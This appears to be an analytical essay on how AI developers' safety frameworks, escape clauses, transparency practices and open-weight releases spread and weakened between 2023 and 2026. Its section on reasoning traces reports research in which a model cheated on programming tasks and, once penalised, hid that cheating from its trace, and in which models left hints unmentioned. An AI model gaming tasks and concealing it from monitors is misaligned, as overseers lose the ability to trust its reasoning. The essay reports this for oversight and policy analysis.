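Evaluators inside a company can check whether it keeps its safety promises only if those promises are precise enough. Developers make most of their promises about catastrophic risks in a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if the safeguards weren't ready. Other companies soon published their own frameworks. By the time Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, several rivals had loosened their frameworks too.

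### How a framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests each new model for it, lists the safeguards a model with that capability must have, and decides in advance what to do if those safeguards aren't ready.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. A direct test would require volunteers to build a weapon, so Anthropic has to infer the answer from indirect evidence, such as questions about laboratory methods and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't.

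In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model fell short of this threshold, which then also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. It therefore switched on safeguards it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Separate programs called classifiers monitor conversations and block dangerous exchanges, though vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it has extra security against theft of the model's weights.

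In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If the classifiers had failed, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back. Under version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to keep or improve these protections, but it no longer promises to stop if it can't.

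### How frameworks spread

The idea came from outside the companies. Karnofsky worked on it with METR in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, and they pitched it to developers. Anthropic published its policy that September. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By early 2026, 12 companies had such policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

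*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, found that companies generally set capability thresholds, test models against them, and plan stronger security and stricter controls on use as models approach those thresholds. It also covers the conditions for halting work, who is accountable, and how companies revise their policies. The vocabulary and details vary. The first version of OpenAI's framework graded each danger from low to critical and allowed the company to release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

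OpenAI, the capabilities leader at the time, was adopting a practice begun by Anthropic, which was well behind it. Williams and Freund think many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, which is better evidence of influence than the fact that Anthropic went first. But METR had offered the same idea to several developers, so OpenAI and Anthropic may both have been partly following METR's advice. Google DeepMind credited the wider debate on responsible scaling, not any one company.

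Most of the later frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, appeared around February 2025, after the companies had promised governments at a summit in Seoul to publish them. The deadline for that promise explains the timing better than another company's example does. Even so, six companies that had made the same promise had not published a framework when SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, compared the policies.

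Anthropic's example probably mattered most at the start, because it gave the others a finished document to work from and showed that a company could publish one and keep competing. This lowered c in the copying condition. Companies also gave up little by adopting the frameworks in 2023, because their models were still well below the thresholds that would have required a pause.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

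*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI comparison by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), scored all 12 policies on 65 criteria taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion its framework doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may"). The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. One researcher scored each group first, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

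These are the results for some of the companies, from a 2026 revision of the study. Anthropic's result is based on version 2.2 of the RSP, which still had the pause commitment.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
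| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copied the best answer to each criterion from whichever framework had it. It would score three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow from banks and airlines as well as from each other. For example, only Anthropic describes in detail a senior officer responsible for the framework. So companies copied the general form of a framework much more readily than its strongest parts, as one would expect if critics notice a missing framework but rarely read the ones that exist.

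Low scores do not prove that a company is careless. Stelling and colleagues judged documents rather than conduct, and they deliberately chose a demanding standard. A company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI did less when it released Grok 4 without the test results its framework had led people to expect.

Some of the gaps are still important. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference, and Anthropic and OpenAI were still arguing with evaluators over this in October 2026.

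The companies with the most capable models do not always have the strongest frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI, which scored highest, have also held the lead in capabilities for most of the time since 2023. But Google, which took the lead twice in 2025, scored below G42, an Abu Dhabi company that has never been close to the lead. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which may have raised its score. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers gave the best answer. That may be because a company with weaker models can promise a lot without expecting to have to deliver it soon.

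### Escape clauses

METR saw in 2023 that a company that paused alone could lose out to less careful ones, and suggested that companies write some flexibility into their policies. A developer could continue past a threshold if it thought the risk from other developers' models was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including lobbying intensively for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

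Anthropic's first version had a very narrow clause of this kind. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. In October 2024, version 2.0 broadened the clause. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

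OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025, saying that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would publicly acknowledge any such change. Meta's threshold also depends on other developers' models. A model crosses it only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model would not cross it if a competitor's model already made the same attack possible.

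The argument for these clauses is that a company is at a disadvantage if it must follow a rule whatever its competitors do. The argument against them is that they can lower every company's standards. Suppose three companies block 99%, 98% and 90% of dangerous requests, and each is allowed to drop to the level of the weakest. All three can then settle at 90%, and the most careful company lets through ten times as many dangerous requests as before. If the weakest falls to 80%, the others can follow, although none of them decided that 80% was safe.

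Comparing risks raises the same problem. If five developers each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would only cut the total from 10% to 8%, and all five can use that as a reason to continue.

METR's proposal partly addressed this, because publicly admitting that its own work is unsafe would embarrass a company and might push governments to act. The deterrent is weaker if a company can invoke the clause by revising a document instead of announcing an emergency.

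### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, without ever having announced that it was using its escape clause. Its main reason was that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead, Anthropic argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

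The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The ASL-3 protections are in the first group. At higher thresholds, the old policy would have required security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights. The new policy makes this a recommendation to the industry.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and tightens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic knows too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in, which it expects to happen often. In such cases, the old policy favoured caution, while the new one gives Anthropic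 less reason to add safeguards.

Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends on being ahead. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the revised text, which says Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic had no such lead for most of 2026, when it and OpenAI were within weeks of each other. Such a promise would have had the most force if OpenAI had made it in 2023.

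Anthropic also raised one of its most important thresholds. Under the old policy, it had to explain in detail how it was controlling the risk once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but acknowledged that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the entry-level threshold.

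In version 3.4, a model crosses the replacement threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means that two years of progress happen in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, that is a ninefold gain. At double speed, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

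The timing looks bad, since Anthropic dropped a requirement just as it was struggling to say that the requirement didn't apply. In the company's defence, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as its judgement, without waiting until the report was required under the threshold. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had also been pushing for the change for about a year.

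### What Anthropic added

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a promise to publish more information. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In the report, Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the danger. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals such as research projects on unusually strong security, and says publicly whether it has met them.

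If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it has to explain its reasoning. When this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. These rules keep part of METR's idea that a company should have to admit when it is going ahead despite a serious danger.

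The update also commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better than its own and it can adopt them at a similar cost. In the earlier example, a company at 90% would have to aim for 99%. If every developer made this promise, one company's better safeguard could raise standards across the industry. But the cost condition limits the promise to safeguards that a company would have fairly little reason to refuse, and competitors rarely publish enough detail to show whose safeguards work better.

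Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of revisions. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4, in July, did not restore the old commitment, although Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require it.

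### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky believes that the RSP achieved a lot, though not mainly through the threat of a pause. His best example is the classifiers Anthropic uses to defend against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model to ignore its rules. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers because the policy required strong defences, and getting them to work took far more than research. Engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that companies selling Claude on other platforms used the same protections.

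Many of the people involved had other priorities, but a published goal that the leadership supported gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have got such strong defences without one, though he is less sure they were worth all the effort. He is also lukewarm about the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to limit how quickly data could leave its servers, which makes the very large files that hold a model harder to steal, but he fears it drew attention away from many duller improvements.

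The next set of safeguards was harder to achieve. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready for government-backed attackers without stopping development, possibly for years. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the thresholds were further off than they seemed. Karnofsky concluded that a public goal works best if it is ambitious but achievable.

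He also thinks the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. Announcing that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have done the company enormous damage, so there was great pressure to find that it hadn't. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but says he felt the pressure himself.

Karnofsky thinks a pause would not necessarily have alarmed anyone else, because a company can lose confidence that a model is safe long before it can show that the model is dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, and despite an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects a company that paused on inconclusive evidence to appear to be raising a false alarm.

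The distortion Karnofsky describes is a real problem, but Anthropic could have addressed it without dropping the consequence, by letting an independent body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky argues, in part, that few organisations were able to do this in early 2026, and that the safeguards were out of reach regardless of who made the decision. The first point became weaker in October, when METR moved into Anthropic's offices.

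### The people who thought it was binding

Many of the critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had let people understand the old one. One said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, often in answer to complaints that Anthropic was speeding up the race. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. These critics accepted that details would change, but saw the promise to stop at a dangerous threshold as the point of the whole policy. They thought a company had not committed itself to anything if it could rewrite the commitment as soon as it became hard to keep.

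Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression of a binding promise, but he never saw a voluntary pause as a core aim. He wanted the policies to push companies to work harder on safeguards, to try out rules governments could later adopt, and to build agreement about the dangers. He notes that his own writing at the time discussed escape clauses. When critics said people had relied on the pledge, he replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

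The record supports some of what each side says. The escape clause was in the footnotes, and Anthropic always had the power to revise the policy. But the summary at the front of version 2.2 made the promise appear unconditional. Any recruit or customer who chose Anthropic because of that promise gave the company a benefit for a commitment it never had to honour. People will probably value such a promise less when the next company makes one.

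Some critics also doubted that Anthropic was doing enough about the competitive pressure it blamed. They argued that if competition forces a company to give up a safeguard it believes in, the company should campaign loudly for governments to remove that pressure. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic's efforts seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning implied.

Their verdict is mixed. They disliked the update at first, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention that a worrying paragraph in a Risk Report won't. They became more positive as they studied the update, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option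 to a promise the company would not have kept.

They still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals. They also worry that it sets its own targets and judges its own progress. Version 3.0 required an outside review only for extremely capable models, and then only if Anthropic had removed important information from the public report.

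### Did rivals follow Anthropic down?

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of what competitors might do. The seven experts on its panel judged that this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The institute told Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0 of its safety framework and Google DeepMind to reverse its own backsliding.

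The highest grade was Anthropic's C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. That could partly explain the harsh grades, but anyone can compare the wording of the old and new frameworks.

The dates don't suggest that version 3.0 started the decline.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
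| October 2024 | Anthropic | Broadens its escape clause |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| August 2025 | xAI | Drops a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards and changes "would" to "may" in many places |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | May take competitors' models into account when deciding whether a risk is acceptable |
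| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the pause commitment |

Stelling and colleagues compared the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks before and after these changes. xAI's draft set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published a month later, left them out. Google DeepMind had defined one danger as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Its new version refers only to "historical rates", which are much harder to test against. The company also replaced the names of the three councils that oversaw its decisions with "appropriate governance function".

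Neither company clearly explained these changes, whereas Anthropic published its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may simplify its public text while improving its internal practices. Without an explanation, though, outsiders can't tell whether those practices have become stronger or weaker.

Better evidence of Anthropic's influence is that it broadened its escape clause in October 2024, six months before OpenAI introduced one. OpenAI may have taken the idea from Anthropic, but it may equally have taken it from METR, which had recommended such clauses to everyone in 2023, or have seen the same competitive problem. The models were also getting close to the thresholds by then, so promises that had required almost nothing of the companies in 2023 were becoming burdensome for all of them at once. This shared pressure explains the timing of the retreat better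 than imitation does.

Version 3.0 may still make further retreats easier, because a rival that wants to drop its own pause commitment can now point out that the company with the best-known one has given it up. Karnofsky thinks little is lost if other companies copy the new version, because he doesn't believe any of them would have paused for long because of such a policy. He hopes they will also copy the Risk Reports and Roadmaps, and that readers will compare the results. Williams and Freund fear that some companies will relax their commitments without adding the extra disclosure, which would dilute a policy that Anthropic had already weakened.

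## Openness: research papers, model weights and reasoning traces

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover what its models might do but don't explain how to build one. The leading developers have mostly stopped publishing that information. A developer can be open about the research behind a model, its weights, and its reasoning traces, also called chains of thought. The leader's example seems to have mattered most for research papers. Companies trailing the leader set the practice for weights, and one of them eventually got the leader to change its own.

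### What GPT-4's report left out

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the sources of its training text and many of its training settings. Other leading laboratories published similar details, even when they kept their models private. Researchers wanted credit for results that others could check, and companies wanted to hire those researchers.

In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* broke with this custom. It covers GPT-4's test results at length, including a score around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and describes how OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The only details it gives about the model itself are that GPT-4 is a transformer (the standard design for language models), that it learned from public and licensed data, and that OpenAI then adjusted it using human feedback. OpenAI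 withheld the model's size, the hardware and amount of computing power used, the training method and how it assembled the data.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing of the company's two reasons, though he expected the other, safety, to become more important. He also thought OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

Outsiders had to guess how large GPT-4 was. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated from a graph in OpenAI's report that the model had about 17 trillion parameters. By the same reasoning, training it would have taken about 28 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 20 times as many as in the largest dataset anyone had reported. An estimate with such an odd implication is of little use for working out how quickly AI is advancing.

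### Did Google follow?

In April 2022 Google published a detailed paper on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. When it reported on PaLM 2 in May 2023, it withheld the model's size and architecture. The change came two months after GPT-4's report, so it looks like imitation.

But Google had begun to change before OpenAI's report appeared. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff to share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. Three months earlier, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a hugely popular product built on the transformer, which Google researchers had invented and described in a public paper in 2017. Google later tightened the restrictions. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made approval harder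 to get.

OpenAI therefore influenced Google mainly as a competitor. GPT-4's report probably made the change easier to defend, because it was hard to insist that a serious developer had to provide technical details when the best model came without them. Anthropic launched its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4 and did not give its size either.

Secrecy also spreads more easily than a delay, because a company that copies it saves work and stops helping its competitors. The company loses some credit and perhaps some recruits, but that loss shrinks once other employers are just as secretive.

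### What the Transparency Index can measure

The Stanford researchers who graded o3's system card also work with colleagues at other universities on an index that compares developers more widely. A company can earn one point on each of 100 indicators, which cover what it discloses about the resources that went into its model, the model itself, and how people use it. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was meant partly to track whether the industry was becoming more open.

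| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies wrote for the index |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for seven; the researchers compiled the other six |

Much of the sharp rise and later collapse in the averages comes from how the researchers measured openness. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts the companies had not published before. The average company disclosed new information on nearly 17 indicators. In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies, and only seven agreed to write a report, half as many as the year before.

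*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) had warned that later editions might make indicators stricter where most developers already met them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also changed the questions, keeping just nine indicators unchanged, adapting 36 and adding 55 new ones. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

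The nine unchanged indicators can explain at most nine points of the 17-point fall, so at least eight must come from new or altered indicators. A company could lose those points without becoming more secretive. The set of companies also changed, and xAI, added in 2025, scored only 14.

The records of individual companies are better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. In any given year all six faced the same questions, so a stricter test alone would not obviously explain these changes in rank.

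OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind their models. Anthropic discloses nearly everything OpenAI discloses and a good deal more, but both scored in the middle of the table, along with Amazon, Google and Meta. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a high one. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses and is far behind the leaders in capabilities, scored 95 overall. Its example has evidently not put much pressure on the companies with more capable models.

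### Why a company that is behind gives its model away

Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, adapt it and sell access to it. Competition between these sellers pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model, so the developer gives up most of the profit it could have made by selling access itself.

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up income from selling access. In return, it gets users, free improvements from outside programmers, and software that other people build around the model. If those benefits are worth 20 to any developer, one in fifth place that earns only 5 from selling access gains by publishing. The leader earns 100 from selling access, so it keeps its weights private.

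Publishing also hurts the leader by limiting what it can charge. Suppose an open model costs a customer $2 per million tokens, and the leader's better model is worth $3 more to that customer. The leader can charge at most $5, even if the customer would have paid $15 with no alternative. As the open model catches up, that limit falls towards $2.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a growing fear that open models will reduce the leading companies' profits. They judge that two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

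Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that in September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla has campaigned for open software for decades and wants open models to win, but it also reports that they reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and blames a lack of good tools for running them. Some customers evidently pay a leading developer for convenience as well as capability, which partly protects it from pressure to cut prices.

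### How GPT-3's secrecy produced open rivals

When OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an interface, some developers, including AI21 Labs and the Chinese company Inspur, copied the arrangement. Others tried to make similar models more widely available. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Meta followed in May with OPT-175B, and BigScience, an international research project, released BLOOM that summer.

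Meta and BigScience both justified their releases by complaining that a few companies controlled access to these models and that this held back research. This is unusually clear evidence of a leader's influence, since its rivals cited its conduct as a reason to do the opposite, a pattern called reactive diffusion.

Open versions of GPT-3 took about two years to appear, and by then Google and DeepMind had built better models. The open versions therefore probably did little to speed up the leading developers, though they gave many academics a large model to study.

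The GPT-3 paper helped other teams copy the model. EleutherAI used training settings from the paper because it couldn't afford to search for its own. Knowing all of GPT-3's settings would have saved a team copying the model perhaps 1% to 20% of its computing costs. Access to the training code as well might have saved EleutherAI two months, but Meta, with its large engineering staff, perhaps only two weeks. These are rough guesses, but they help explain why OpenAI, which had already withheld GPT-3's weights, later withheld GPT-4's training details.

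### How DeepSeek changed OpenAI's mind

Meta kept publishing weights. It offered its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within days. That July it began letting most businesses use Llama 2 for free. When Meta released Llama 3.1 a year later, Mark Zuckerberg said that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue, as it would a closed developer's, because selling access to them was not Meta's business.

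In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that anyone could use, change or sell. Within two weeks Sam Altman wrote in a public question-and-answer session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. He added that not all of his colleagues agreed and that changing course was not the company's top priority.

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It presented them as a way for the world to build on American AI with democratic values. Later that month Altman told CNBC that without the release the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this was a major reason for the decision, though not the only one.

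OpenAI led in capabilities at the time, so this is a case of trailing companies changing the leader's conduct, as its chief executive acknowledged. But OpenAI published the weights of only a weaker model, and when it released GPT-5 two days later, it kept those weights private. A leader loses few sales by publishing a model well below its best, and it still wins over some developers who would otherwise have built on a rival's.

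### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the day a publicly released closed model first scored as high as each open-weight model and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
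|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

The lag grows every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open model. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind that day. Raschka notes that companies may have had equally good private models earlier, so the real lag could be longer.

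In September, Mozilla estimated the gap at a little over four months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could fall nine months behind if American restrictions on computing power and new defences against copying slow them further.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the main Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, which looks like a gap of more than three months. Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt the index so that developers can't train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. If such training had raised open models' earlier scores more than closed models', the new gap is more realistic. But the new index also added tests of other abilities, such as avoiding invented answers, which may explain part of the gap.

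If a company restricts a dangerous ability to vetted users, then even by the longest estimate, anyone will be able to download a model with a similar ability less than a year after a comparable closed model goes on public sale, unless the developers of open models also withhold the ability.

### Meta and the Chinese developers in late 2026

Some Chinese AI firms have begun to take precautions against hacking before they release their models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3.

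In August, Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* that Alibaba would publish the weights of its flagship model, Qwen3.8-Max, a week after launch. By November, Alibaba had unveiled a newer flagship without publishing its weights.

Pressure from their own government is a better explanation for the Chinese developers' restrictions than the example of American companies, which had been restricting their own models for months. In October China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and "world-leading" language models might also face limits abroad. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) had argued in August that Beijing wanted both openness and control and hadn't settled the balance. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) described the October proposal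 as a reminder that Beijing could stop the releases, although it had not done so.

Meta now does much the same as OpenAI did in 2025. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Ergo took the American record within seven weeks. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* recalls Zuckerberg's argument that a few companies should not control advanced AI. But Meta wants to keep its stronger model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

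Meta and Alibaba, which had done more than almost anyone to make open weights normal, both held back the weights of their best models in late 2026. We would expect this from the simple example of the developer in fifth place, because a company loses more by publishing a model when it could earn more from selling access to it.

### Who hid the reasoning traces

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked through problems at length before answering. Users could read only a summary of this reasoning, written by the model. OpenAI said it hid the full trace because of user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning.

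Developers have a competitive reason to withhold a model's reasoning traces, because anyone who collects them can train another model to imitate them, which is a form of distillation. For its R1 release, DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked reasoning, and the smaller models became much better at mathematics.

The argument about monitoring is that a trace helps catch bad intentions only if the model writes it freely. If customers could read every word, OpenAI would have been tempted to train the model to keep its reasoning polite, which would have made the trace worse evidence of what the model was doing.

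DeepSeek showed users R1's full reasoning trace, which it could hardly have kept secret with the weights public. Other companies became more open for a while. In February 2025 OpenAI began to show more detailed summaries, and Anthropic displayed the whole trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But in May Anthropic began summarising the longer traces of its Claude 4 models, and Google replaced the raw traces it had been showing developers with summaries.

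OpenAI's practice of hiding reasoning traces therefore became standard among the leading companies, though two of them first tried showing the traces. Those two may have imitated OpenAI, but all three had the same reason to worry about distillation, and DeepSeek had just made that worry more concrete. Tom's Hardware describes hidden traces as an added obstacle for Chinese developers in 2026. Several of those developers deny that their progress came from distilling American models.

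### An appeal to keep traces readable

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Its first author was Tomek Korbak, then at the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper argues that models often have to reason in words to solve hard problems, which gives overseers a chance to notice a plan to cheat or deceive. It asks developers to measure how well a monitor can read their models' traces, publish the results in system cards, and take them into account when deciding how to train a model.

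The researchers called this opportunity fragile, and an OpenAI experiment from that March shows why. OpenAI had found a model writing in its trace that it would cheat on programming tasks. When the company penalised such thoughts during training, the model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. A developer could also lose readable traces by adopting a model design that reasons in numbers instead of words.

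Traces are imperfect evidence even without such training. Anthropic added hints to test questions and found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its trace only 25% of the time and R1 39%. Finding a plan to deceive in a trace is therefore important, but failing to find one doesn't show that the model is honest.

The appeal is for readable traces, which need not be public. A company can hide them from customers and still let its own monitors or an outside evaluator read them. Four large developers agreed to this kind of outside access in METR's pilot study.

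That is good evidence for the easiest part of the appeal. The harder part would be giving up a training method that makes a model more capable but its traces less readable. Outsiders cannot easily see such a decision, and a company has little reason to publicize the times it chose capability. Evaluators who can follow a training run, as METR has agreed to do at OpenAI, are much better placed to find out.

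### What secrecy protects

The case for secrecy is strongest for weights. Once they are public, the developer loses control of them, and attackers can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. A developer can reduce the risk by testing for the worst case before release. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of the High level in its framework. A model near the frontier is more likely to fail such a test.

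When a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can't study how the model works inside, and the company can change or withdraw it while they are testing it. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that developers also rarely share training code, so other teams can't reproduce their results.

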